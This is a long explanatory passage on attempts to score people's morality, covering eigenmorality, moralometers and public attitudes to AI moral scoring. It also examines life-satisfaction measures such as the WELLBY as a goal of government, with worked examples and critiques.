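Some of the same researchers did try to turn the answers into a decision procedure. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.3 million visitors to estimate how each would judge any pair of outcomes. They then combined these estimates into a rule for choosing between outcomes that nobody had voted on, and presented the system as a proof of concept. Anyone who wanted to use such a system without its preference for executives would have to remove that preference by hand, and could not use the votes to justify the change.

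## Scoring individual people

Visitors to the Moral Machine spared criminals less often than dogs, so many of them seem to have thought that a person's moral record should affect who dies in a crash. A car that followed this preference would need a way to score that record. One proposal is to calculate each person's score from how they treat everyone else. Another is to measure a person's overall goodness much as psychologists measure personality.

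### Aaronson's eigenmorality

In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts by defining a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This looks circular, because we have to know who is moral before we can apply it. Google's PageRank, an earlier method for ranking web pages, has a similar circularity. It counts a page as important if other important pages link to it, yet it can still rank every page.

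The solution is to start everyone with the same number of moral credits and update the scores in rounds. In each round, a person's new score is the sum of the current scores of the people they cooperate with, so cooperating with a high scorer earns more than cooperating with a low scorer. After enough rounds, the proportions between people's scores normally settle, and these proportions are the result. Mathematicians call a stable set of proportions like this an eigenvector, hence the name "eigenmorality".

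Aaronson and his former student Tyler Singer-Clark defined two versions. In "eigenjesus", a complete refusal to cooperate counts as 0, so you never lose credit by being kind to a bad person. In "eigenmoses", it counts as −1, so you gain credit by refusing to cooperate with someone whose score is negative, and lose credit by cooperating with them. Aaronson's example is a woman who knowingly marries an unrepentant armed robber. Her love for him can lower her score under eigenmoses but not under eigenjesus.

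In an invented example, a village has ten people. Eight of them cooperate only with one another, and the other two cooperate only with each other. Each person also counts as cooperating with themselves.

| Round | Eigenjesus: each of the eight | Eigenjesus: each of the two | Eigenmoses: each of the eight | Eigenmoses: each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
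| 2 | 64 | 4 | 60 | −60 |
| 3 | 512 | 8 | 600 | −600 |

Under eigenjesus, each of the two minority members has a quarter of a majority member's score after one round and a sixty-fourth after three. Only the proportions matter, so the two end up close to zero. They are as kind to their own group as the eight are to theirs, but their group is smaller.

Under eigenmoses, the two groups get equal and opposite scores. The pattern of cooperation is equally consistent with either group being the good one, so the result depends on the starting credits. The eight come out as good only because everyone started with the same credit, which gave the larger group more in total. If each of the two had started with 5 credits and each of the eight with 1, the first round would have given each of the two +2 and each of the eight −2, and the second round +20 and −20.

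### A tournament for moral programs

Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, applied the scores to simple computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma. He aimed to offer a method of moral analysis, not to argue for any one moral view. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same pair plays many turns and can react to earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this game famous with a tournament in the late 1970s. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first turn and then copies its opponent's last move.

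Singer-Clark looked only at how often each program cooperated with each opponent, not at the points it won. By Aaronson's account, a program that always cooperates came first under eigenjesus and one that always defects came last, as the mathematics guarantees. Tit for Tat was in the middle, below its more forgiving variants. Under eigenmoses, Tit for Two Tats, a more patient variant, came first. Tit for Tat came sixth, and the program that always cooperates scored below the median. The program that always defects came last again, although the mathematics didn't guarantee it this time. Aaronson thought these rankings matched intuition fairly well.

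A smaller tournament shows more clearly why constant cooperation does badly under eigenmoses. Axelrod's *Calculate Morality Metrics*, part of the guide to a software library for these games, describes one with four players: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, Tit for Tat, and Grudger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects. Eigenjesus gives the defector 0 and the other three 0.58 each. Cooperating with the defector adds nothing to a player's score, because the defector's own score is 0. Eigenmoses gives Tit for Tat and Grudger 0.60, the constant cooperator 0.37 and the defector −0.37. The constant cooperator loses points for cooperating with the defector, whose score is negative.

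These results show that the formulas do roughly what their designers intended, but they show little about people. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) points out that it is unclear how to apply the method when neither choice is obviously the cooperative one. A more serious problem, according to the paper, is that a player's morality depends on who else is playing. In the village, if six of the eight moved away, the remaining two pairs would get equal scores under eigenjesus. The original pair would then count as being as moral as anyone there, without having changed how they treat people. Other studies have nevertheless used both scores, including *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which examines language models playing the same game.

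### The 98% and the 2%

Aaronson described a case in which his scores give badly wrong results. In it, 98% of the players are always nice to each other and always cruel to the remaining 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose or darker skin. The 2% are nice to each other and mean to the majority in return. According to Aaronson, under both versions of the score the 98% come out as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil. He observed that many people have thought about morality this way for much of history, but that the result would make modern readers uncomfortable.

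The computer scientist Luca Trevisan made the objection more precise in a comment on the post. A crime syndicate that everyone hates for its crimes could get the same scores as an equally large ethnic minority that everyone hates for being different, because the rates of cooperation could be identical. Aaronson replied with a new definition that accounts for time and knowledge, under which a moral agent defects first only against someone it has good reason to think immoral. If the 98% defected first against the 2% because of their noses, the 98% did wrong, and the 2% were only retaliating. Shunning a stranger for his looks would count against you even if he later turned out to be a terrible person.

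This is an improvement, but it only works if we can tell who started the conflict. If both groups refuse to cooperate the first time they meet, because their parents warned them about each other, the record is again the same for both. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good reason. A majority that grew up with false stories about long-nosed criminals may believe it has one, and we can't tell from a table of who cooperated with whom that the stories are false.

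Aaronson claimed only that, in the simplified world of the tournament, some formula of this kind should be able to identify moral and immoral players roughly as we would. He denied that the majority's will always defines what is right, and he accepted that choosing between eigenmoses and eigenjesus is itself a moral judgement, so no such formula can be the ultimate basis of morality. The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Goldstein makes the same point in *Plato at the Googleplex* (2014). A Google programmer tells Plato that we could define justice by having millions of people rate moral judgements and rate each other's ratings. Plato gets him to see that he would first have to choose a formula for combining the ratings.

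Aaronson answers that Google's engineers also needed some prior idea of importance before they could rank web pages, and that their ranking is still extremely useful. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because people can usually recognize a useless search result, while those best placed to correct a moral ranking may be high scorers who see nothing wrong with it.

People would also change their behaviour once the score mattered. In the village, after one round of eigenjesus, cooperating with one of the eight is worth 8 credits and cooperating with one of the two is worth 2. An ambitious newcomer would therefore gain more by befriending people everyone already admires than by helping an outcast. The two could respond by registering seven imaginary villagers who cooperate only with their side, giving them nine members against eight. Repeated updating would then push the scores of the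 eight towards zero.

Aaronson's plan for "eigendemocracy", which would identify experts by finding out whom people trust, has a similar problem. A commenter noted that Google can learn from links because people mostly make them for reasons other than influencing its rankings. If people declared their trust only to influence political decisions, they could choose the decision first and then claim to trust whoever supported it. Aaronson admitted that he had no very good solution.

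### What a moralometer would have to do

Eigenmorality starts from how people treat each other and ignores much else that we care about, such as motives. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) ask whether any instrument could measure all of it, and call this imaginary instrument a "moralometer". Schwitzgebel (2025) wrote on his blog that, as far as he knew, their paper was the first systematic map of the difficulties. He is a philosopher who has long been sceptical about self-knowledge, while Jessie Sun is a psychologist who measures moral character in her own research. Their shared conclusions are more persuasive because she remains considerably more optimistic than he does.

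A moralometer could be flexible or fixed. With a flexible measure, someone rates how moral a person is, perhaps from 0 to 100, and decides for themselves what "moral" means. A fixed measure uses criteria researchers chose in advance, for example by averaging a person's scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty. If one criterion is not eating meat, a person who eats it loses points even if they see nothing wrong with it.

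Sun and Schwitzgebel set four conceptual requirements for a measure of people's morality. There must be general facts about how good people are. The measure must correctly identify which characteristics are good or bad, and it must give each the right weight. It must also apply clearly and consistently across people, groups and times.

If nothing is morally right or wrong, there is no moral goodness for a moralometer to measure. Sun and Schwitzgebel set such extreme views aside but take milder ones seriously. Cultures may reasonably differ about the age of sexual consent, for example, which is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey. Circumstances matter too, so giving away an unexpected $100 is less admirable if your children need the money for dental work. Flexible measures therefore have an advantage, provided the judge knows the local standards and the person's situation. A person's goodness could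 also combine several qualities rather than being a single inner one, just as socioeconomic status combines income, education, occupation and wealth whether or not they are correlated.

Identifying the good characteristics is harder than it seems. When students at two American universities rated how relevant various traits were to morality, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98. But people who agree that compassion matters can still disagree completely about conduct. Activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate may think highly of their own morals and badly of each other's. Adolf Eichmann apparently admired the moral character of his fellow Nazis. Researchers could instead rely on majority opinion, but most people once accepted slavery. They could also adopt an ethical theory, but philosophers have not agreed on one.

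It is also hard to decide how much weight each virtue should get. Sun and Schwitzgebel compare Tara, who is stingy but fair, with Nicholle, who is generous but has favourites. If generosity and fairness are incommensurable, there may be no exact answer to who is more moral. They think rough comparisons are still possible. We don't need exact weights to see that Martin Luther King Jr. was a better man than Stalin, even if neither was wholly good or wholly bad. But a moralometer that could make only rough comparisons would be of little use to an employer choosing between Tara and Nicholle.

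A utilitarian can in principle put every act on one scale, but calculating an act's score may be impossible in practice. Sun and Schwitzgebel borrow an example from the television comedy *The Good Place*. A man loses four moral points for giving his grandmother a dozen roses, because exploited workers picked them, the growers used toxic pesticides, and the profits went to a racist billionaire.

Flexible measures fail most clearly on consistency. Suppose two judges, Ishtpreet and Barny, know Abigail and Chien-Ho equally well and agree about all their traits. Ishtpreet thinks morality consists of compassion and fairness, while Barny gives equal weight to compassion, fairness, respect for authority and purity. The example is Sun and Schwitzgebel's, with invented numbers.

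| | Compassion | Fairness | Respect for authority | Purity | Ishtpreet's total | Barny's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Chien-Ho | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 26 |

Ishtpreet ranks Abigail above Chien-Ho, and Barny ranks them the other way around. Someone who sees only their overall ratings can't tell whether they disagree about the two people or about morality.

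A fixed measure avoids this by applying the same criteria to everyone. But the same behaviour can have a different moral value in different lives, as when a rich person and a poor person each give $10 to charity. A fixed measure may also differ too much from what people ordinarily mean by "moral". A strictly utilitarian moralometer would give a low score to someone who is very kind to their family but never donates, and a higher score to someone who is horrible to everyone nearby but saves two lives a year through donations. A utilitarian may accept that ranking, but it would not help much in predicting whom people trust or admire. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider purely flexible measures untenable and fixed ones better, but they doubt that any fixed measure would satisfy most theorists.

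### Collecting the evidence

Even researchers who agreed on a definition would have to find out how people think and behave. The easiest way is to ask them. People know more about their own motives and history than anyone else, but they also have the most to gain from a good rating. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kinder and more honest than the average member of the community, and higher on every other prosocial trait except being law-abiding. In another study, people who answered a personality questionnaire as part of a job application claimed to be much fairer than people who answered it for research, by 0.86 standard deviations.

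If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. The greater danger is that the worse person gets the better score, which Sun and Schwitzgebel call a rating inversion. A man who knows little about sexism may sincerely believe he is free of it, while a woman who has thought about it carefully notices traces of it in herself. Nobody yet knows how common these inversions are.

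Friends and colleagues have less at stake, but they see only part of a person's life. They also tend to be generous, and on average they rate people even more positively than people rate themselves. The ideal informant knows the person well but doesn't particularly like them, and such informants are rare. Averaging the answers of a friend, a partner and a colleague would reduce individual errors, but it wouldn't help much if all three shared the person's bad values.

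Researchers can also observe behaviour directly. Bank records could show that someone gave $2,000 to charity, but not whether she did it to impress her friends. Scores can also reflect people's circumstances. One widely used altruism questionnaire asks whether people have helped push a stranger's car out of the snow, which puts anyone in a warm country at a disadvantage. When Carlson and Crockett asked online workers why they kept a bonus instead of donating it, 47% gave financial need as their main reason, though experimenters often treat keeping money in an economic game as selfish.

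The acts that reveal the most about a person's morals are either very rare, like donating a kidney, or hidden, like cheating on taxes. Some researchers have had volunteers carry a device that records 30 seconds of sound every ten minutes for a week or two. The recordings can capture someone comforting a friend, but they are much less useful for detecting lies. Trained listeners also agree only modestly about what they hear.

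Genetic tests and brain scans are harder to fake, but Sun and Schwitzgebel think all existing biological measures are too indirect or too noisy to show how moral an individual is. They expect the correlation between any practical moralometer's scores and people's real goodness to be small to medium at best. If the correlation were 0.3, and both quantities were normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen people would be the better person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

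### Measuring less

These problems are smaller when researchers claim less. Compassion and honesty are narrower ideas than morality, so there is less to disagree about, although they are still difficult to measure. A study of whether a philosophy class persuades students to eat less meat only has to measure how much meat they eat, not whether the vegetarians among them are better or more compassionate people. Researchers can also state their assumptions, for example by reporting how far someone fulfils five listed duties without calling the result "morality".

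Some answers that are useless as measures of goodness can still be informative about something else. The prisoners' ratings, for example, are good evidence of how moral the prisoners think they are. Noisy scores can also be useful for comparing groups, as long as the errors are similar in each group. Sun and Schwitzgebel are much more cautious about using such scores to decide whom to hire or admit to a university.

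One objection is that employers, voters and people on first dates already judge character, often badly, so even a mediocre moralometer might be an improvement. Sun and Schwitzgebel answer that people usually have some doubts about their own impressions and remain open to new evidence, but might trust a scientific-looking score too much to keep looking. Different people also make somewhat different errors. If one employer wrongly takes an applicant for a cheat, the next may judge her more accurately, unless they both rely on the same moralometer and so make the same mistake.

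That objection and the reply are both compatible with a poor measure sometimes being better than none. Sun and Schwitzgebel allow that a good enough moralometer might be one factor among many in evaluating political candidates. But politicians would have good reason to study the test. The public needs to know how it works to challenge its results, and that knowledge would help candidates fake a good score.

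### Would people accept a machine's score?

In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023) studied attitudes to one possible moralometer, an AI system that scores people's morals from traces of their behaviour. They did not study ratings that people give each other, such as those between Uber drivers and passengers.

In the first study, a representative sample of 446 people in the UK rated how acceptable it would be for AI to measure each of 17 traits, and how well they thought it would do so. Ten of the traits were moral, such as bravery and sexism. For moral traits, 40% found measurement by AI unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable, compared with 35% and 29% for non-moral traits such as leadership, and 49% and 24% for traits related to mental health. People who expected AI to measure a trait well also tended to find it more acceptable. But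 people who dislike the idea may doubt AI's accuracy for that reason, so this doesn't show that better accuracy would make people more accepting.

Purcell and Bonnefon then tested whether people overestimate how unusual their morals are. They sorted participants into 16 profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They showed everyone a bar chart of how common the 16 profiles were among 131,015 earlier respondents to the same questions, without saying which bar was which, and asked them to pick the bar for their own profile. In the first version, with 495 participants, 88% thought their profile was rarer than it was. The second version, with 496 participants, paid for correct guesses, but people still underestimated how common their profile was.

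The 88% probably exaggerates how special people feel. Someone with the most common profile can only guess correctly or too low, so even people choosing bars at random would often underestimate how common their profile is. The sample was also atypical. The earlier working paper, *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (2022), reports that 386 of the 495 participants were women and that participants averaged about 25 years old.

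In the last study, 506 people said whether they thought AI would do better with typical or unique moral profiles. On average, they expected it to do worse with unique ones. The more they expected this, the worse they thought AI would do at scoring them personally. An analysis that Purcell and Bonnefon had not planned in advance suggested that this link held only among people who thought AI had at least some extra trouble with unique profiles.

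Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people may keep resisting such scores even if the technology improves. They did not test whether people would prefer a human judge, or whether they would feel differently about a specific use, such as a dating profile. Distrust of a score can be justified even when people's reasons for it are mistaken. Someone with the most common moral profile in the country may wrongly think she is too unusual for a machine to understand, but she would still be right to ask who chose the weights.

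### What a score does to the person who has one

Even people who doubt a score may start to live by it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this happens in *Value Capture* (2024). A person has values that are rich and often hard to put into words. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, which eventually dominates her reasoning. Nguyen's examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on social media, students' grades and academics' citation counts.

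Suppose Ruth visits lonely neighbours because she wants to be a good friend. She joins a volunteering app that awards ten points for each visit. If the points earn her a discount at a local shop, she may cut her visits from an hour to ten minutes to fit in more. This is an ordinary perverse incentive, because she still knows what a good visit is and would probably return to longer ones if the discount ended. In value capture, she comes to believe that six short visits make her a better friend than one long one. Ending the discount then wouldn't lengthen her visits, because she is no longer aware of sacrificing anything.

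Nguyen thinks numbers have this effect partly because they are convenient. Ruth can compare 60 points with 10 at a glance, but comparing two conversations takes effort. A number is also easier to defend in public. If someone asks whether she has done any good this month, "600 points" sounds more definite than a description of how a widower seemed to cheer up. Institutions prefer such figures for similar reasons. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, Nguyen argues that numbers are easy to pass between people who know nothing of each other's circumstances because the numbers leave out most of those circumstances.

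Nguyen thinks the main harm is to autonomy. Part of governing your own life is working out what your values mean in practice and revising them as you learn from experience. Ruth might discover that one neighbour needs practical help more than company, or that she is better at listening than at cheering people up. If she has adopted the app's idea of friendship, these discoveries no longer change her aims. The app's designers wanted a figure they could add up across thousands of volunteers, so there is no reason to expect it to suit Ruth or her neighbours. Nguyen compares adopting values this way to buying clothes off the rack instead of having them tailored.

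A popular score can also make people's aims more alike. Nguyen cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools, applicants had more reason to ask what kind of legal education they wanted, because schools had different strengths and missions. Afterward, many simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. A widely used moralometer could have the same effect on character. Someone who might have become unusually brave or patient would have a reason to work on whatever raised their score.

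In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores can bring joy in games and be so deadening elsewhere. A climber or a chess player adopts a narrow goal for a while because pursuing it is absorbing, and can drop it when the game ends. We can also choose among many games and change the rules of the ones we play with friends. A grade or a performance rating is much harder to walk away from, because other people use it to decide what happens to us. Ruth could treat her points as a game if they stayed on her phone, but not if employers asked to see them.

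There is also a good case for scoring people. A simple rule makes self-deception harder, and it can get people to act and help others hold them to account. Someone who cares about generosity only vaguely may give almost nothing and never notice, but if she had decided to give away 10% of her income, she would know whether she had done it. If a charity receives public money to visit lonely people, taxpayers are entitled to know whether the visits took place, and they can't be expected to rely on the volunteers' feelings about how things are going. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need such figures and that publishing them can expose bias and corruption.

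The reply seems fairly simple when the score is for personal use. Ruth can count her visits and still sometimes ask whether the count reflects what she cares about. She isn't captured as long as she is willing to overrule the number. Accountability is more difficult, because a charity can't compare its volunteers if each of them may revise the measure. It could use the figures only to check that the visits happened, and ask the neighbours whether the visits were any good. It would then have no single number showing which volunteer was the best friend.

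## Life satisfaction as the goal of government

In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) argue that wellbeing should be the goal of government. One of the colleagues, the British economist Richard Layard, has long campaigned for this idea. The group prefers to measure wellbeing with one survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

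Proponents of this goal add up a policy's effects on different people, as Bentham did, but officials don't have to guess how intensely anyone feels, because citizens rate their own lives. The unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A government with a fixed budget would rank every possible policy by the extra WELLBYs it produces per pound and fund them in that order until the money ran out. Later proposals would then have to produce at least as many WELLBYs per pound as the last policy funded.

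A government that aimed to raise life satisfaction would probably spend more on mental health. In a British survey, the factors Frijters and colleagues consider explained 19% of the variation in adults' life satisfaction. Income accounted for only about a tenth of that 19%, and mental health and relationships accounted for more. Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY* compares 31 policies and finds that mental health programmes save more than they cost, while the Winter Fuel Allowance, a heating payment to British pensioners, costs over $100,000 per WELLBY.

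### The Treasury's price for a point of satisfaction

The British government has adopted the WELLBY as a unit for appraising public spending, but it has not adopted life satisfaction as its goal. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) supplements the Green Book, the officials' manual for weighing the costs and benefits of public spending. The guidance values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower figure is meant to be consistent with the value the government already put on a year of healthy life, and that the upper figure comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

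Suppose a council has £1 million and can pay either for a course for 500 unemployed people or to restore a park near 6,000 residents. The course raises each participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the same effect as in an HM Treasury example. The other figures are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.

| | Course | Park |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 500 | 6,000 |
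| Average gain in points | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Duration in years | 2 | 2 |
| WELLBYs | 200 | 240 |
| Value at £13,000 each | £2.6 million | £3.12 million |
| Value at £10,000 to £16,000 each | £2.0–3.2 million | £2.4–3.84 million |
| Cost per WELLBY | £5,000 | £4,167 |

The park has the higher total whatever price the council puts on a WELLBY, because the same price multiplies both totals. The price matters when the council compares WELLBYs with something else, such as the cost of the project.

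The result is more sensitive to how long the benefits last. If residents get used to the park and their gain halves in the second year, the park produces only 180 WELLBYs and the course scores higher. HM Treasury tells analysts to take such adaptation into account. It also warns that small changes are unlikely to produce realistic estimates. An average gain of 0.02 could mean that one resident in fifty answers one point higher.

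HM Treasury has not replaced the £13,000 figure. Its *Green Book (2026)* keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for its value. An MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she would update that guidance, and she announced no new value, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). A briefing on the work of Isaac Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, puts a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

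The 2026 Green Book also tells officials that no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money. They have to consider risks, who gains and who loses, and benefits they can't price. The council could therefore choose the course because unemployed people need help more, even if the park produces more WELLBYs.

Extending people's lives raises another problem. *WELLBY* (Frijters and Krekel, 2025) presents the unit as a measure of both the quality and the length of life, so somebody has to decide which score is no better than being dead. If that score is 0, ten extra years at a satisfaction of 5 are worth 50 WELLBYs. Frijters and colleagues mention a British study that put the score at about 2. If it is 2, those ten years are worth only 30 WELLBYs, and ten more years for someone who answers 1 count as a loss of 10, even if she very much wants to live.

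### Can we average the answers?

People on the course might mostly answer 3 or 4, and people near the park 7 or 8. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies of life satisfaction typically assume that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everyone. If a point near the bottom of the scale were worth a quarter more than a point near the top, the course would produce the equivalent of 250 WELLBYs, more than the park.

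The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that survey answers can't settle such comparisons. The answers are ordinal, meaning they rank levels of satisfaction without showing how far apart those levels are. Suppose everyone in Northtown answers 6, while half of Southtown answers 4 and the other half 9. We can assign amounts of satisfaction to these answers in two ways.

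| | Even labels | Uneven labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of someone who answers 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Satisfaction of someone who answers 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Satisfaction of someone who answers 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Northtown's average | 6 | 6 |
| Southtown's average | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Both sets of labels keep the answers in the right order, and nothing people in either town have said rules out either set. But Southtown's average satisfaction is higher than the other town's under the first set and lower under the second.

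This reversal is possible because Southtown has both the lowest answers and the highest. If its less satisfied half answered 6 instead of 4, no relabelling could put its average below Northtown's. Bond and Lang point out that even then we couldn't be sure Southtown was more satisfied on average, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Northtown's people might all have been close to answering 7, while the people in Southtown who answered 6 almost answered 5. Bond and Lang think real surveys will hardly ever meet the conditions needed to rule out a reversal without further assumptions.

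Researchers usually add an assumption, such as that the underlying feelings follow a normal distribution. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't fix the ranking unless the two groups' feelings vary by exactly the same amount. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2. Group A looks happier. Now stretch the top of the scale by replacing each person's level x with eˣ, which leaves everybody in the same order. The mean of the new values is

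e raised to the power (old mean + half the old variance).

That comes to e^1.5, or about 4.5, for group A, and e^1.8, or about 6.0, for group B, so group B is now happier on average. If the group with the higher mean also had the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale instead could reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang used transformations like these to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the relationship between happiness and age.

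One response is to compare medians, as Le-Yu Chen and colleagues did in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022), because relabelling the scale doesn't change who is in the middle of a group. This works well for comparing how satisfied the typical person is in each group, but WELLBYs are sums, and to add up gains we need to know their size.

Other researchers have looked for evidence that the steps between answers are roughly even. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. A person's rating of their feelings predicted what they did next better than a combined set of economic and social facts about them. As people's ratings of their job, partner or neighbourhood rose, their likelihood of leaving fell in a fairly straight line.

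We would expect a straight line if each step stood for the same change in feeling and each change in feeling had the same effect on behaviour. But a straight line could also appear if both were uneven and the unevenness cancelled out. Kaiser and Oswald's results are therefore strong evidence that the answers contain real information, but weaker evidence that we can average them. Frijters and colleagues argue that ratings must be comparable between people because they match common sense, for example by being higher among people with jobs and good health. But the ratings could match common sense even if the steps were quite uneven. In Southtown, for example, the people who answer 9 are better off than the people who answer 4 under either set of labels.

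In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times to get more information from each answer, since someone who is clearly very satisfied tends to answer faster than someone wavering between two options. The results of their online survey contradicted the usual assumptions about how feelings are distributed in some cases, but on the whole supported the conclusions that researchers had drawn from those assumptions.

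*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), by Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, re-examines published studies to see how uneven the scale would have to be to turn a positive effect into a negative one. They consider the problem real but manageable, because many reversals would require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, has also held a workshop on which assumptions matter most for which comparisons.

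That seems the right question, since the answer varies from case to case. If a mental health programme saves money and a heating payment costs over $100,000 per WELLBY, moderately uneven steps won't change which one buys more life satisfaction for the money. The council's choice is much closer. The course becomes the better choice if a point near the bottom of the scale is worth more than 1.2 times a point near the top, and none of this research is precise enough to rule that out.

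### People who get used to deprivation

Even perfectly comparable ratings could be a poor guide to how well people's lives are going. Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that people who live with lasting hardship often learn to want little and to enjoy small comforts. A landless labourer or a wife whose husband controls her life may report being fairly satisfied, but Sen thinks it would be a serious mistake to conclude that they lack little.

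In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows in Bengal were among the most deprived people. The survey was about health, not life satisfaction, and the widows may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. Whatever the reason, their answers would have misled an official deciding which group needed a doctor.

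Adaptation gives deprived people surprisingly high satisfaction scores, and it also distorts the changes in satisfaction that WELLBYs measure. Suppose 1,000 women who never went to school rate their lives at 7 on average. A government offers them classes, where they learn what they have missed and what the law entitles them to, and their average falls to 6.5 for two years. The classes count as a loss of 1,000 WELLBYs, or £13 million at the Treasury's price, though Sen would say that the women now see their situation more clearly.

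Advocates of the WELLBY can reply that people adapt less than Sen's examples suggest. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed almost 54,000 people in Germany for *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016). Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and recovered little, if at all, while they stayed poor. This is good evidence that people do not get used to everything, but it is less relevant to Sen's labourer, who may never have known another life and has no richer neighbour to compare himself with.

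Stable ratings also have two possible explanations. A man who loses the use of his legs and later returns to answering 7 may feel as satisfied as before, or he may now use "7" for a life he would once have called a 5. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik examined the second possibility in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025) by comparing people's current ratings with how they rated their own past. They estimate that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, while average ratings hardly moved because people kept reinterpreting the scale. They suggest that the same process helps explain why Ukrainians have reported about as much life satisfaction during the war as before it.

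The estimate depends on people's memories of how satisfied they used to be, which may be wrong. But if Prati and Senik are even partly right, a government that maximised average ratings could overlook a great improvement or a great disaster.

If people truly stop minding a loss, Layard and others would rather spend money on something people don't adapt to, such as depression, than on reversing the loss. This is reasonable for the loss of a fast car, but harder to accept for the loss of the right to vote or to leave home without permission, because a person can have a claim to these freedoms even if she has stopped missing them.

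### Arneson's pill

Sen's labourer has no choice but to adapt, but someone could also adapt on purpose. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines taking a pill that would make him lose interest in everything he is devoted to, including his spouse, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He would want only things like casual sex, mindless work and watching television. Because these desires are so easy to satisfy, he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime.

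Arneson was discussing the theory that a good life consists in satisfying one's desires, but we can adapt his example to survey scores. If he would rate his life at 8 for the next forty years without the pill and at 9 with it, the pill is worth 40 WELLBYs, or £520,000, and would be very good value for any health service. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, the pill doesn't deceive him, because he really would be watching television and be content.

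People are often wrong about what will make them happy, but Arneson wouldn't be making that mistake if he ignored the forecast and refused the pill. A student who expects to hate a job she would in fact enjoy has misjudged tastes she already has. Arneson will have the new tastes only if he takes the pill, so refusing it doesn't neglect anything he cares about now or would care about later without it.

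Most people would agree that nobody may force the pill on him, but this only limits what others may do to him. It leaves open whether he would be better off, which is what the WELLBY should measure. If he took the pill by accident, nobody would have wronged him, but his family could still be sorry for him as well as for themselves.

*Change Your Desires to Fit the World* describes a similar choice. Faith can become an astronaut, or take a pill and become a pilot. In either career, she will want to be doing exactly what she is doing. If her "welfare score" is the same in both lives and only the score matters, she has as much reason to choose one as the other. Some theories of wellbeing avoid this conclusion by judging her future by what she would want now if she could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences.

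A theory of that kind would let Arneson refuse the pill, but it has drawbacks. Someone with severe depression may want nothing from the future, even after careful thought, and we would still want to count her recovery as a benefit. Adopting the theory would also mean abandoning the WELLBY, since people would no longer be asked how satisfied they are with the lives they end up living.

No such pill exists, so Arneson's example tests the goal and doesn't predict what governments will do. But there are milder versions. Frijters and colleagues want schools to teach emotional skills, which mostly help children do things they already want to do, such as making friends. A lesson that taught them to stop minding damp housing would also produce WELLBYs, and would be much cheaper than repairing the houses.

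### Once the answers decide budgets

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law could also affect a national happiness index. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2009), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue that honest measurement would not last, because a government whose success depends on the index has a reason to manipulate it, and respondents who know what the index is for have a reason to misreport their feelings.

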